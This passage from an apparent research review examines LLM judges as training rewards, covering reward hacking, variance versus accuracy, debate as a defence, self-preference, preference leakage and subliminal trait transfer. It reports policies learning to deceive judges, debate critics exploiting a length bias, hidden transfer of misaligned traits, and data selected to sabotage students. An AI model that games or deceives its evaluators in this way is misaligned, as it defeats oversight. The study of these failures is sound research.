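Large differences in agreement do matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges with the majority vote of a panel of reference judges. The weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, matched the panel on 76 to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, on 92%. The study tested the policies trained with each judge on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical questions. With the weaker judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the final checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

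HealthBench was independent of both the training judge and the panel, so this result is fairly good evidence that a more accurate judge can delay or reduce hacking. A longer run might have ended differently, because the stronger judge is the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive after at least 700 steps.

It also matters whose answers the accuracy test contains. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five conventional reward models on different mixtures of answers. Some answers came from the policy the researchers were about to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the rest from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' answers. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. The table shows three of the five models, along with the true reward and a compressed version of it. Variance measures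 how widely a model's rewards spread across the policy's answers to the same prompt, after the researchers put all the models on a common scale.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
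| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Liu and colleagues' agreement test doesn't measure accuracy on the policy's own answers, because they took both their training and test answers from other models. Testing a judge on the policy's own answers would be more informative, but those answers change during training, so a single test at the start can't find flaws that appear only in later answers.

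### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A perfectly accurate judge can also give a poor training reward, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues prove that when the variance of the scores is low, the policy improves slowly, however accurate the reward model is.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%. Their true order, from worst to best, is A, B, C, D.

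| Judge | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Second judge | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 5 of 6 | 0.1 |

In simple policy-gradient training, the first push towards an answer is proportional to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For answer D, this is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 with the first judge and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 with the second. The second judge is less accurate and wrongly scores B above C, but it pushes the policy towards D, the best answer, about 27 times as hard.

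Razin and colleagues' theorem sets a lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement, and this limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. The first judge's variance is 1/800 of the second's, so its limit is about nine times higher.

In their experiment, the compressed version of the true reward ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general, because there were only a handful of reward models and the researchers had built one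 of them to be perfectly accurate with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High reward variance doesn't make up for inaccurate rewards. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not the highest true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking of judges can be right for every policy.

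Low variance does no harm when a perfectly accurate reward model is used only to pick the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, GRPO reduces the problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the two judges' rewards would then push the model towards D with nearly equal strength. But the division also magnifies noise when scores are almost identical. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO.

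### Defences and their measured effects

The KL penalty is the most common defence, but it did little in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge and saw similar reward hacking at all four.

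Warnings in the judge's prompt also failed. After seeing manipulative answers in early trials, Liu and colleagues told the judge to give such answers very low grades, and clearly marked where each answer began and ended. After they found the final deceptive strategy, they rewrote the prompt several times to target it, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it. They suggest combining several judges or training a judge on deceptive answers, but tested neither.

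Developers can also update the judge during training, as Ye and Benton did with expert comments. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a benefit from this. Retraining the proxy at *k* equally spaced stages of reinforcement learning should raise the final true score by b · d · log k, assuming the constants stay the same from stage to stage. Gao and colleagues didn't test that assumption.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) is the most direct test of a defence. In its version of debate, the same model answers a mathematics problem as the solver and argues that the answer is wrong as the critic. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stays fixed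 throughout training, and the researchers used correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while the share of problems it solved fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers.

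Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the 2-point gain. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a policy that stays near its peak is safer to train than one that soon declines. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the stability may therefore come from slower training, since each step optimized the solver less strongly against the judge.

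Debate also rewards the critic for exploiting the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they left the critic less room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues think the players in a debate will usually learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. Hacking began sooner with an even weaker judge, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this.

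All of these tests used mathematics problems, where a critic can point to a false step and the judge can check it. A short story or a piece of advice has fewer errors that can be checked this way, so the judge may have to rely more on how persuasive the critic's objection sounds.

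## Which of the teacher's errors and preferences does the student inherit?

A student judge can pick up errors and preferences from the teacher's labels, from its own pretrained base model, or from text whose visible content is unrelated to them. The evidence is uneven, partly because most of the experiments trained models to answer questions rather than to judge answers.

### Self-preference in the labels

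A teacher's labels can pass on self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) studied this bias in news summaries and linked it to a model's ability to recognize its own text.

The newest measurement comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without being told which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its own model gave it from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the difference is 2.

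All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so it doesn't depend on a judge being told which answer is its own. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Every judge ranks the same answers, so writing better answers doesn't raise a model's score on this measure. But the measure can't show why a judge disagrees with the others. A model that has learned a false claim about a drug will include it in its answer and then approve of it when judging, even if it has no bias towards its own answers. A student trained to copy the labels learns the mistake whether it comes from a false claim or from self-preference.

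### Bias or better answers?

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers to count how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is the worse one. A high win rate for a judge's own answers isn't evidence of bias, because a model that writes the best answers should rank them first. In one set of results, the average rate of choosing the worse answer ranged from 39.6% for Gemma 2 27B to 67.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 50% for random choice.

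Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a judge that failed a question may also be unable to judge the answers to it. They replace the judge's own bad answer with another model's bad answer and compare the two results:

bias = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

In both cases, the alternative is the same better answer. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval questions, where three other language models decided which answer was better.

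| Judge's size (parameters) | Picks its own worse answer | Bias after the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge was close to guessing and chose other models' bad answers as often as its own. The largest chose its own bad answers less than half as often as the smallest did, but about half of that rate was specific to its own answers. Across 9 datasets and 16 models, comparing how often judges chose their own and other models' bad answers explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

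Students mainly inherit a teacher's consistent errors, so a large teacher may make fewer mistakes than a small one but still pass on more self-preference.

Another way to separate bias from quality is to estimate both at once. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses a regression that adjusts for how strict each judge is and how often each model's answers are unacceptable. After these adjustments, its judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were still modestly more lenient towards models from their own family.

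Much of self-preference may be a preference for a writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so the sets carried no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. When the sets were labelled by author, the models gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to the rest, even when the labels were false. In the medical rankings, by contrast, naming the authors slightly weakened the bias, so the effect of a label seems to depend on the task.

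### Favouring one's own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge can also favour models trained on text from the judge or a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another.

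The preference leakage score compares two judges' win rates for the same students. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, but Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The average of the two is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so the same calculation gives 16.9%. The score is the mean of the two results, 18.4%. It measures how much the judges disagree in favour of their own students, but it can't show which judge is more biased. Human ratings of 100 questions suggested that, of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, Gemini was the most biased and Llama the least.

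Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text. The table gives the average score on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between the text's author and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author had itself learned from the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Author had itself learned from the judge's text, different prompts | 22.3% |
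| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model, so a developer's model can inherit it even if the developer never uses the judge's own text. The low score for judges from a different series is harder to interpret because those judges were also older and weaker. The effect was not universal. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, the score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students.

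In the DPO version, which is the closest to learning from a judge's labels, the students first learned from human-written examples, and the large models only picked the better answer in each pair. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, so training on a model's choices seems to transfer its preferences much less than training on its writing does. By the same reasoning, a student judge that copies whole critiques might inherit more than one that copies labels, but Li and colleagues didn't train any judges.

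Style accounted for much of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing. It grew steadily with the share of the judge's text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

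Leakage can also keep the developer from noticing inherited errors. If the same model supplies the labels and runs the final test, as gpt-oss-120b did in the experiments with reasoning judges, the student scores higher for sharing that model's preferences.

### Values from the starting model

Even with perfect labels, a student starts with biases from its own pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

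To isolate the cause, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the gap, but overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B still differed from the Llama one after the largest run. Many student judges learn from far less data. *RM-Distiller*, for example, used 10,000 instructions.

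The difference was already present before any preference training. Christian and colleagues treated Llama as if it were a trained version of Gemma, which gives every word an implicit reward. They weighted the usual log-ratio by the word's average probability, so that words neither model would use don't dominate:

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where *p* is Gemma's probability for the word and *q* is Llama's. For the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second lowest. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

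This is good evidence that the starting model shapes a reward model's values, but it covers only one-word answers and conventional reward models. The researchers trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, which may have preserved more of the original model than full training would. Generative judges could be more affected, because they keep the starting model's ability to write. Another developer deliberately preserved that ability when training its reward models, and they showed a clear gap even after more than 630,000 pairs.

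### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through text that doesn't mention it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes everything except numbers. A student fine-tuned on the sequences, without the instruction, then names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

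The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely related models. A slight preference for certain numbers may be linked to a preference for cats in one model's weights but not in another's. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reproduced the effect with cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nief and colleagues found it for several other animals, but not in Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. It appeared with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt: one Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt from its training and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is typically absent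 after full fine-tuning, but they produced it without LoRA by adding penalties that hold the student close to its starting point. The effect therefore isn't purely a LoRA artifact, and the KL penalties common in preference training may also encourage it.

Judges can also pass hidden traits to a policy. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B wrote number sequences, and a copy told to love a particular animal chose the best and worst. Training the neutral model on those choices with DPO shifted its preference towards that animal, strongly for cats and lions but only weakly for pandas. However, the judge scored each sequence by the difference between its log-probabilities with and without the instruction, which removes nearly everything an ordinary judge would respond to.

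In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score as the reward in GRPO. The policy, a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote made-up syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of that model with a preference for one animal, and the reward was the log-probability it gave the policy's text. Kim and Choi compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. Of 48 combinations of model, judge, text and animals, two failed a validity check and 17 clearly showed the judge's preference transferring to the policy. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

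A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and the animals that the policies actually named hardly changed. But undesirable traits also transferred in this way. When judges were told to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, six of twelve combinations showed an effect at the end of training, although in two of those six the policy moved away from the judge's preference.

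None of these experiments trained one judge on another's verdicts or critiques. They establish subliminal learning for ordinary fine-tuning and, more weakly, for policies trained on a judge's scores. It remains a plausible risk for student judges, especially in on-policy distillation. Kim and Choi say that this method has transferred a misaligned teacher's trait in other studies. The effect seems to require that teacher and student start from the same model, as the specialists and student in *RM-OPD* did.

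### Why a majority of copies may not help

Inherited errors do the most damage when a developer relies on several judges to correct one another. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 20% of pairs and five students are each wrong on 20% as well. If their errors are random and independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three err on the same pair:

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

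If all five students repeat the teacher's errors exactly, voting corrects none of those errors. The middle row below describes students that repeat 80% of the teacher's errors and make random errors on 5% of the other pairs.

| The students' errors | Each student wrong | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Mostly the teacher's | 20% | 18.9% | 6.6% |
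| Exactly the teacher's | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. The correlation in the middle row is 0.56, which makes five students worth about one and a half.

Real panels lie between the extremes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21, which made ten judges equivalent to about 3.5. Ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where accounting for them showed no significant difference.

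### Remedies and their measured effect

Using teachers from different model families works well against hidden traits, at least in small models. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination when the judge came from another family, or when it was an 8-billion-parameter model from either family. Leakage between judges from different series was also near zero, which suggests that less closely related models share preferences less strongly.

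Changing model families does much less to reduce ordinary shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did models that were individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors were more dependent among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language-model judges and a different kind of judge. If a developer chooses the best model from each company, the models' errors may therefore be less independent than expected.

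Hidden preferences can sometimes pass to a student that starts from a different model than the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way of selecting ordinary preference pairs so that training on them makes several student models more sycophantic or misaligned. Someone has to select the data for that purpose, so this is more a risk of sabotage than of accidental inheritance.

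Li and colleagues tested remedies for leakage by having GPT-4 judge human-labelled pairs of answers from GPT-4 and its students. They measured bias by subtracting the rate of errors against the favoured model from the rate of errors in its favour, so zero means no bias.

| Remedy | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
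| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last correction helped much. It estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of similar examples, so the developer needs evidence about when the judge is wrong. Roytburg and colleagues also found little evidence that written reasoning reduces self-preference. Paraphrasing failed here, but removing style roughly halved the leakage score in Li and colleagues' other experiment, which used different models and a different measure.

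None of these studies trained a student judge on labels from several model families and then counted the errors it inherited. Mixing families is difficult with on-policy distillation, because a teacher that shares the student's tokenizer often comes from the student's own family. Hidden traits seem to pass most easily between models of the same family.

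## When do copied rewards hold on new tasks and new answers?

A student judge learns from a limited collection of prompts and answers, then has to score others. It may match its teacher on the training data by following a rule that gives different verdicts elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a judge on GPT-4's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Four kinds of change could make its scores less reliable:

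- New prompts: the judge scores summaries of news articles.
- A new domain: it scores computer programs.
- A changed policy: it still scores summaries of Reddit posts, but from a model that has since learned to write differently.
- Answers beyond the teacher: it scores summaries of specialist mathematics papers, and GPT-4 itself can't tell which summary is accurate.

Many experiments change several of these at once. RewardBench, for example, differs from most judges' training data in its prompts, its domains and the models that wrote its answers.

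### Reasoning judges and classical reward models

Mahan and colleagues compared the main forms of reward model in 2024. They trained each one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same preference pairs, then tested it on unseen pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench. After training on UltraFeedback, a Bradley-Terry model, a judge that gave its verdict immediately and a judge that reasoned first all scored 73 to 74% on unseen UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the immediate judge 78.9%, and both beat the Bradley-Terry model.

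The judges differed more after training on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, code and logic problems.

| Judge | Unseen UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | About 94% | Below 50% | Not given |
| Trained, immediate verdict | About 94% | 70.8% | Not given |
| Trained, with reasoning | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |

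The Bradley-Terry model did very well on familiar problems but worse than chance on other reasoning problems. The immediate judge, which gave its verdict as text, still scored below the untrained model there. Compared with the immediate judge, the reasoning judge trained by DPO on its own right and wrong judgments scored slightly lower on familiar problems but 16 points higher on unfamiliar ones. It still scored 3 points below the untrained model on the other subjects. RM-OPD's results outside its three training subjects were similarly mixed.

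The reasoning judges also benefited from a majority vote over 32 sampled judgments. After UltraFeedback training, the vote added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the reasoning judge's 3-point lead there. After UltraInteract training, it added 4.9 points, far too few to explain the 16-point lead.

Mahan and colleagues then varied which model wrote the reasoning that the judge learned from. In this experiment, they trained the judge with three rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The model named in the table wrote the reasoning for the first round, and the judge wrote its own for the other two.

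| Source of the first round's reasoning | UltraFeedback, round 1 | UltraFeedback, round 3 | RewardBench, round 1 | RewardBench, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8B model itself | 68.63% | 67.38% | 77.34% | 77.05% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.50% | 69.58% | 77.09% | 63.43% |
| GPT-4 | 62.85% | 71.73% | 69.58% | 78.29% |

Mahan and colleagues suggest that copied reasoning transfers poorly because the student wouldn't have written it itself. On an unfamiliar problem, the student writes something unlike its training examples and its reasoning goes wrong. RM-R1 raises a similar concern about copied reasoning. The GPT-4 row fits this explanation, because the judge's RewardBench score rose by almost 9 points once it learned from its own reasoning. The 70B row does not fit, because that judge transferred well after copying the larger model, then lost almost 14 points while learning from its own reasoning.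 Liu and colleagues' judges also needed their teacher's reasoning to keep the teacher's scores rising, so copied reasoning doesn't always hurt.

### Why implicit rewards transfer less well

The implicit reward and the classical reward model can share the same starting model, training pairs and loss. They differ only in how they compute the score, yet they behave differently on new data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters on each of three preference collections. They trained each model once with a scoring layer and once with DPO, then tested it on five other collections. The averages over the nine combinations are:

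| Reward | Unseen pairs, same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |

With both rewards, scores fell by more than 10 points on other collections, while the choice of reward changed them by about 3 points. Part of the drop probably comes from the labels. People labelled some collections and GPT-4 labelled others, so a reward model could match one set of annotators perfectly and still disagree with another.

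The usual test, on unseen pairs from the same collection, can favor the method that does worse on other collections. When Gemma 7B learned from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences, its implicit reward scored 75.3% on unseen HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 71.7% for the scoring layer. On the other collections, the implicit reward scored 66.3% and the scoring layer 68.3%.

Lin and colleagues tested new prompts separately by training Gemma 2B on summaries of Reddit posts and testing it on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same annotators labeled both sets. The implicit reward was again less accurate.

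*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* traces the difference to individual tokens. Suppose a model trains on one preference pair, and only its scoring layer changes. Its score for some new answer then changes by

η · g · ⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

where h is the model's internal state after reading an answer, η is the step size and g is a positive number that is larger when the model still ranks the training pair wrongly. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is positive if the new answer's internal state is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. Internal states largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer gains too, even if it shares no words with it.

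The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Suppose a model would continue "the answer is" with "yes" at 40%, "no" at 40% and "certainly" at 20%. If training raises "yes" to 90%, "certainly" can have at most 10%, half its original probability. At β = 0.1, its implicit reward is then about −0.07 or lower, even though it means much the same as "yes".

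The paper tests this with statements that a model can agree or disagree with. The training data favoured agreeing answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" over disagreeing ones such as "My judgement: no". The test used paraphrases of both, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Models with a scoring layer ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked about 2% correctly.

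The wording may help explain why the result is so far below chance. The agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training answers, so training that makes "My" less likely as a first word also lowers the implicit reward of the agreeing paraphrases. Other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result, but the example shows that an implicit reward can depend heavily on a word that has nothing to do with agreement.

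A generative judge that scores an answer by the probability of "Yes" ranked all the paraphrases correctly. It always computes its reward from the same token, whatever words the answer contains. This gives written verdicts an advantage over implicit rewards, at least when the judge has trained on reliable labels.

Some researchers had suspected a different cause: a model with an implicit reward has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. A test of this idea used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model never wrote a valid route itself. Because an implicit reward measures only relative change, training can raise a correct answer's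 reward while the model still almost never writes that answer.

On ordinary preference data, the same paper found that the implicit reward isn't always the worse one. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
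| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The token-level explanation correctly predicts that rewording hurts the implicit reward more, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward did 10 points better on mathematics and code after training on general chat. Lin and colleagues got the opposite result with Gemma 2B. After training on UltraFeedback, its implicit reward scored 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while the scoring layer scored 83.0%. They trained on about 100,000 pairs rather than 2,000, which may account for some of the disagreement. There is therefore good evidence that implicit rewards do worse on new wording, but whether they do worse in new domains is unsettled.

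### What the reward model has learned to favour

A reward model can do well in a new domain without having learned what its developer intended. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) examined this with 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset. It used classical reward models built on Meta's first LLaMA models, so the results may not hold for recent models or for judges that reason.

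Some models transferred surprisingly well to new tasks. A 30-billion-parameter model trained only to judge Python programs picked the better answer for 84% of questions about US history. A natural explanation is that the model had learned a general idea of following instructions.

In other tests, following the instruction meant not giving a normal, agreeable answer, and the reward models often failed. In a simplified version of one test, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions a $100 reward for using them. The models tended to favour the answer with capitals. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognize the kinds of people who write on the internet, who would usually use capitals to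 get the $100.

A simple baseline for the trained models is to pick whichever answer is more probable under the original language model, which is close to ranking answers by the endogenous reward. Although the 30-billion-parameter reward model was trained on correct labels, in new situations it agreed with this baseline on 70% of the test pairs and with the correct label on 66%.

The cause is less clear. The models' reliance on the shortcut of preferring unsurprising answers had a correlation of only 0.2 with how well it had worked in training, which suggests that they didn't learn the shortcut from the training data. Clymer and colleagues propose that reward models more easily pick up features common in pretraining text, but say their evidence for this is weak. Christian and colleagues later found that reward models keep values from their base models, which is consistent with this explanation.

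Larger models did better when the test changed only the subject or format, but on average they did no better on the tests Clymer and colleagues designed to expose models that had learned the wrong rule.

Clymer and colleagues also tried other training methods on 15 difficult shifts. Mass Mean Shift did best. It finds the direction in a model's internal states that separates good answers from bad ones and uses it to score new answers. Its improvement over the simple rule was 12% of the accuracy the model was capable of, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The maximum possible improvement was about 48%. When training and testing used the same kind of data, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94% versus 86% for Mass Mean Shift.

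This comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary fine-tuning, because Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 shifts partly because fine-tuning did poorly on them. Over the larger set, the two methods did equally well on changes of subject and format, and Mass Mean Shift still led by 5 points on the tests for wrong rules. However, Mass Mean Shift was close to or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

### Answers from a changed policy

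To test new answers separately from new prompts, Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but took answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and from a version of it trained with repeated rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled both these pairs and the training pairs, so the experiment measured whether a copy of GPT-4's preferences still agreed with GPT-4 about another model's answers. The implicit reward was again less accurate than the scoring layer. However, neither Llama model had been trained against the rewards being tested, so neither had learned to exploit their errors.

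They then used each reward to train a policy. Gemma 2B wrote eight answers to each prompt, the reward picked the best and worst, and DPO trained Gemma on the pair. The rewards stayed fixed while the policy changed, and the prompts differed from those in the rewards' training data. The table gives each policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the reward | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
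|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The scoring layer produced more than three times the gain of the other reward, although their accuracy had differed by only a few points. Almost all the improvement came in the first round. In *CREAM*, an ordinary self-rewarding loop did serious damage only after the third round, so two rounds are too few to tell how long either reward would have stayed useful.

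Some evidence comes from value models, also called critics, which predict how likely a policy is to finish a partial solution correctly. A critic doesn't judge preferences, and the right prediction depends on the policy, since a strong model may be able to finish a proof that a weak one can't. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared a classical critic, which outputs a number directly, with a generative critic, which reasons before giving a score from 0 to 10. Both learned from Qwen3 8B's attempts at mathematics problems. The table gives the mean squared error of their predictions on four sets of problems.

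| Problems | Difference from training | Classical critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH 500 | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
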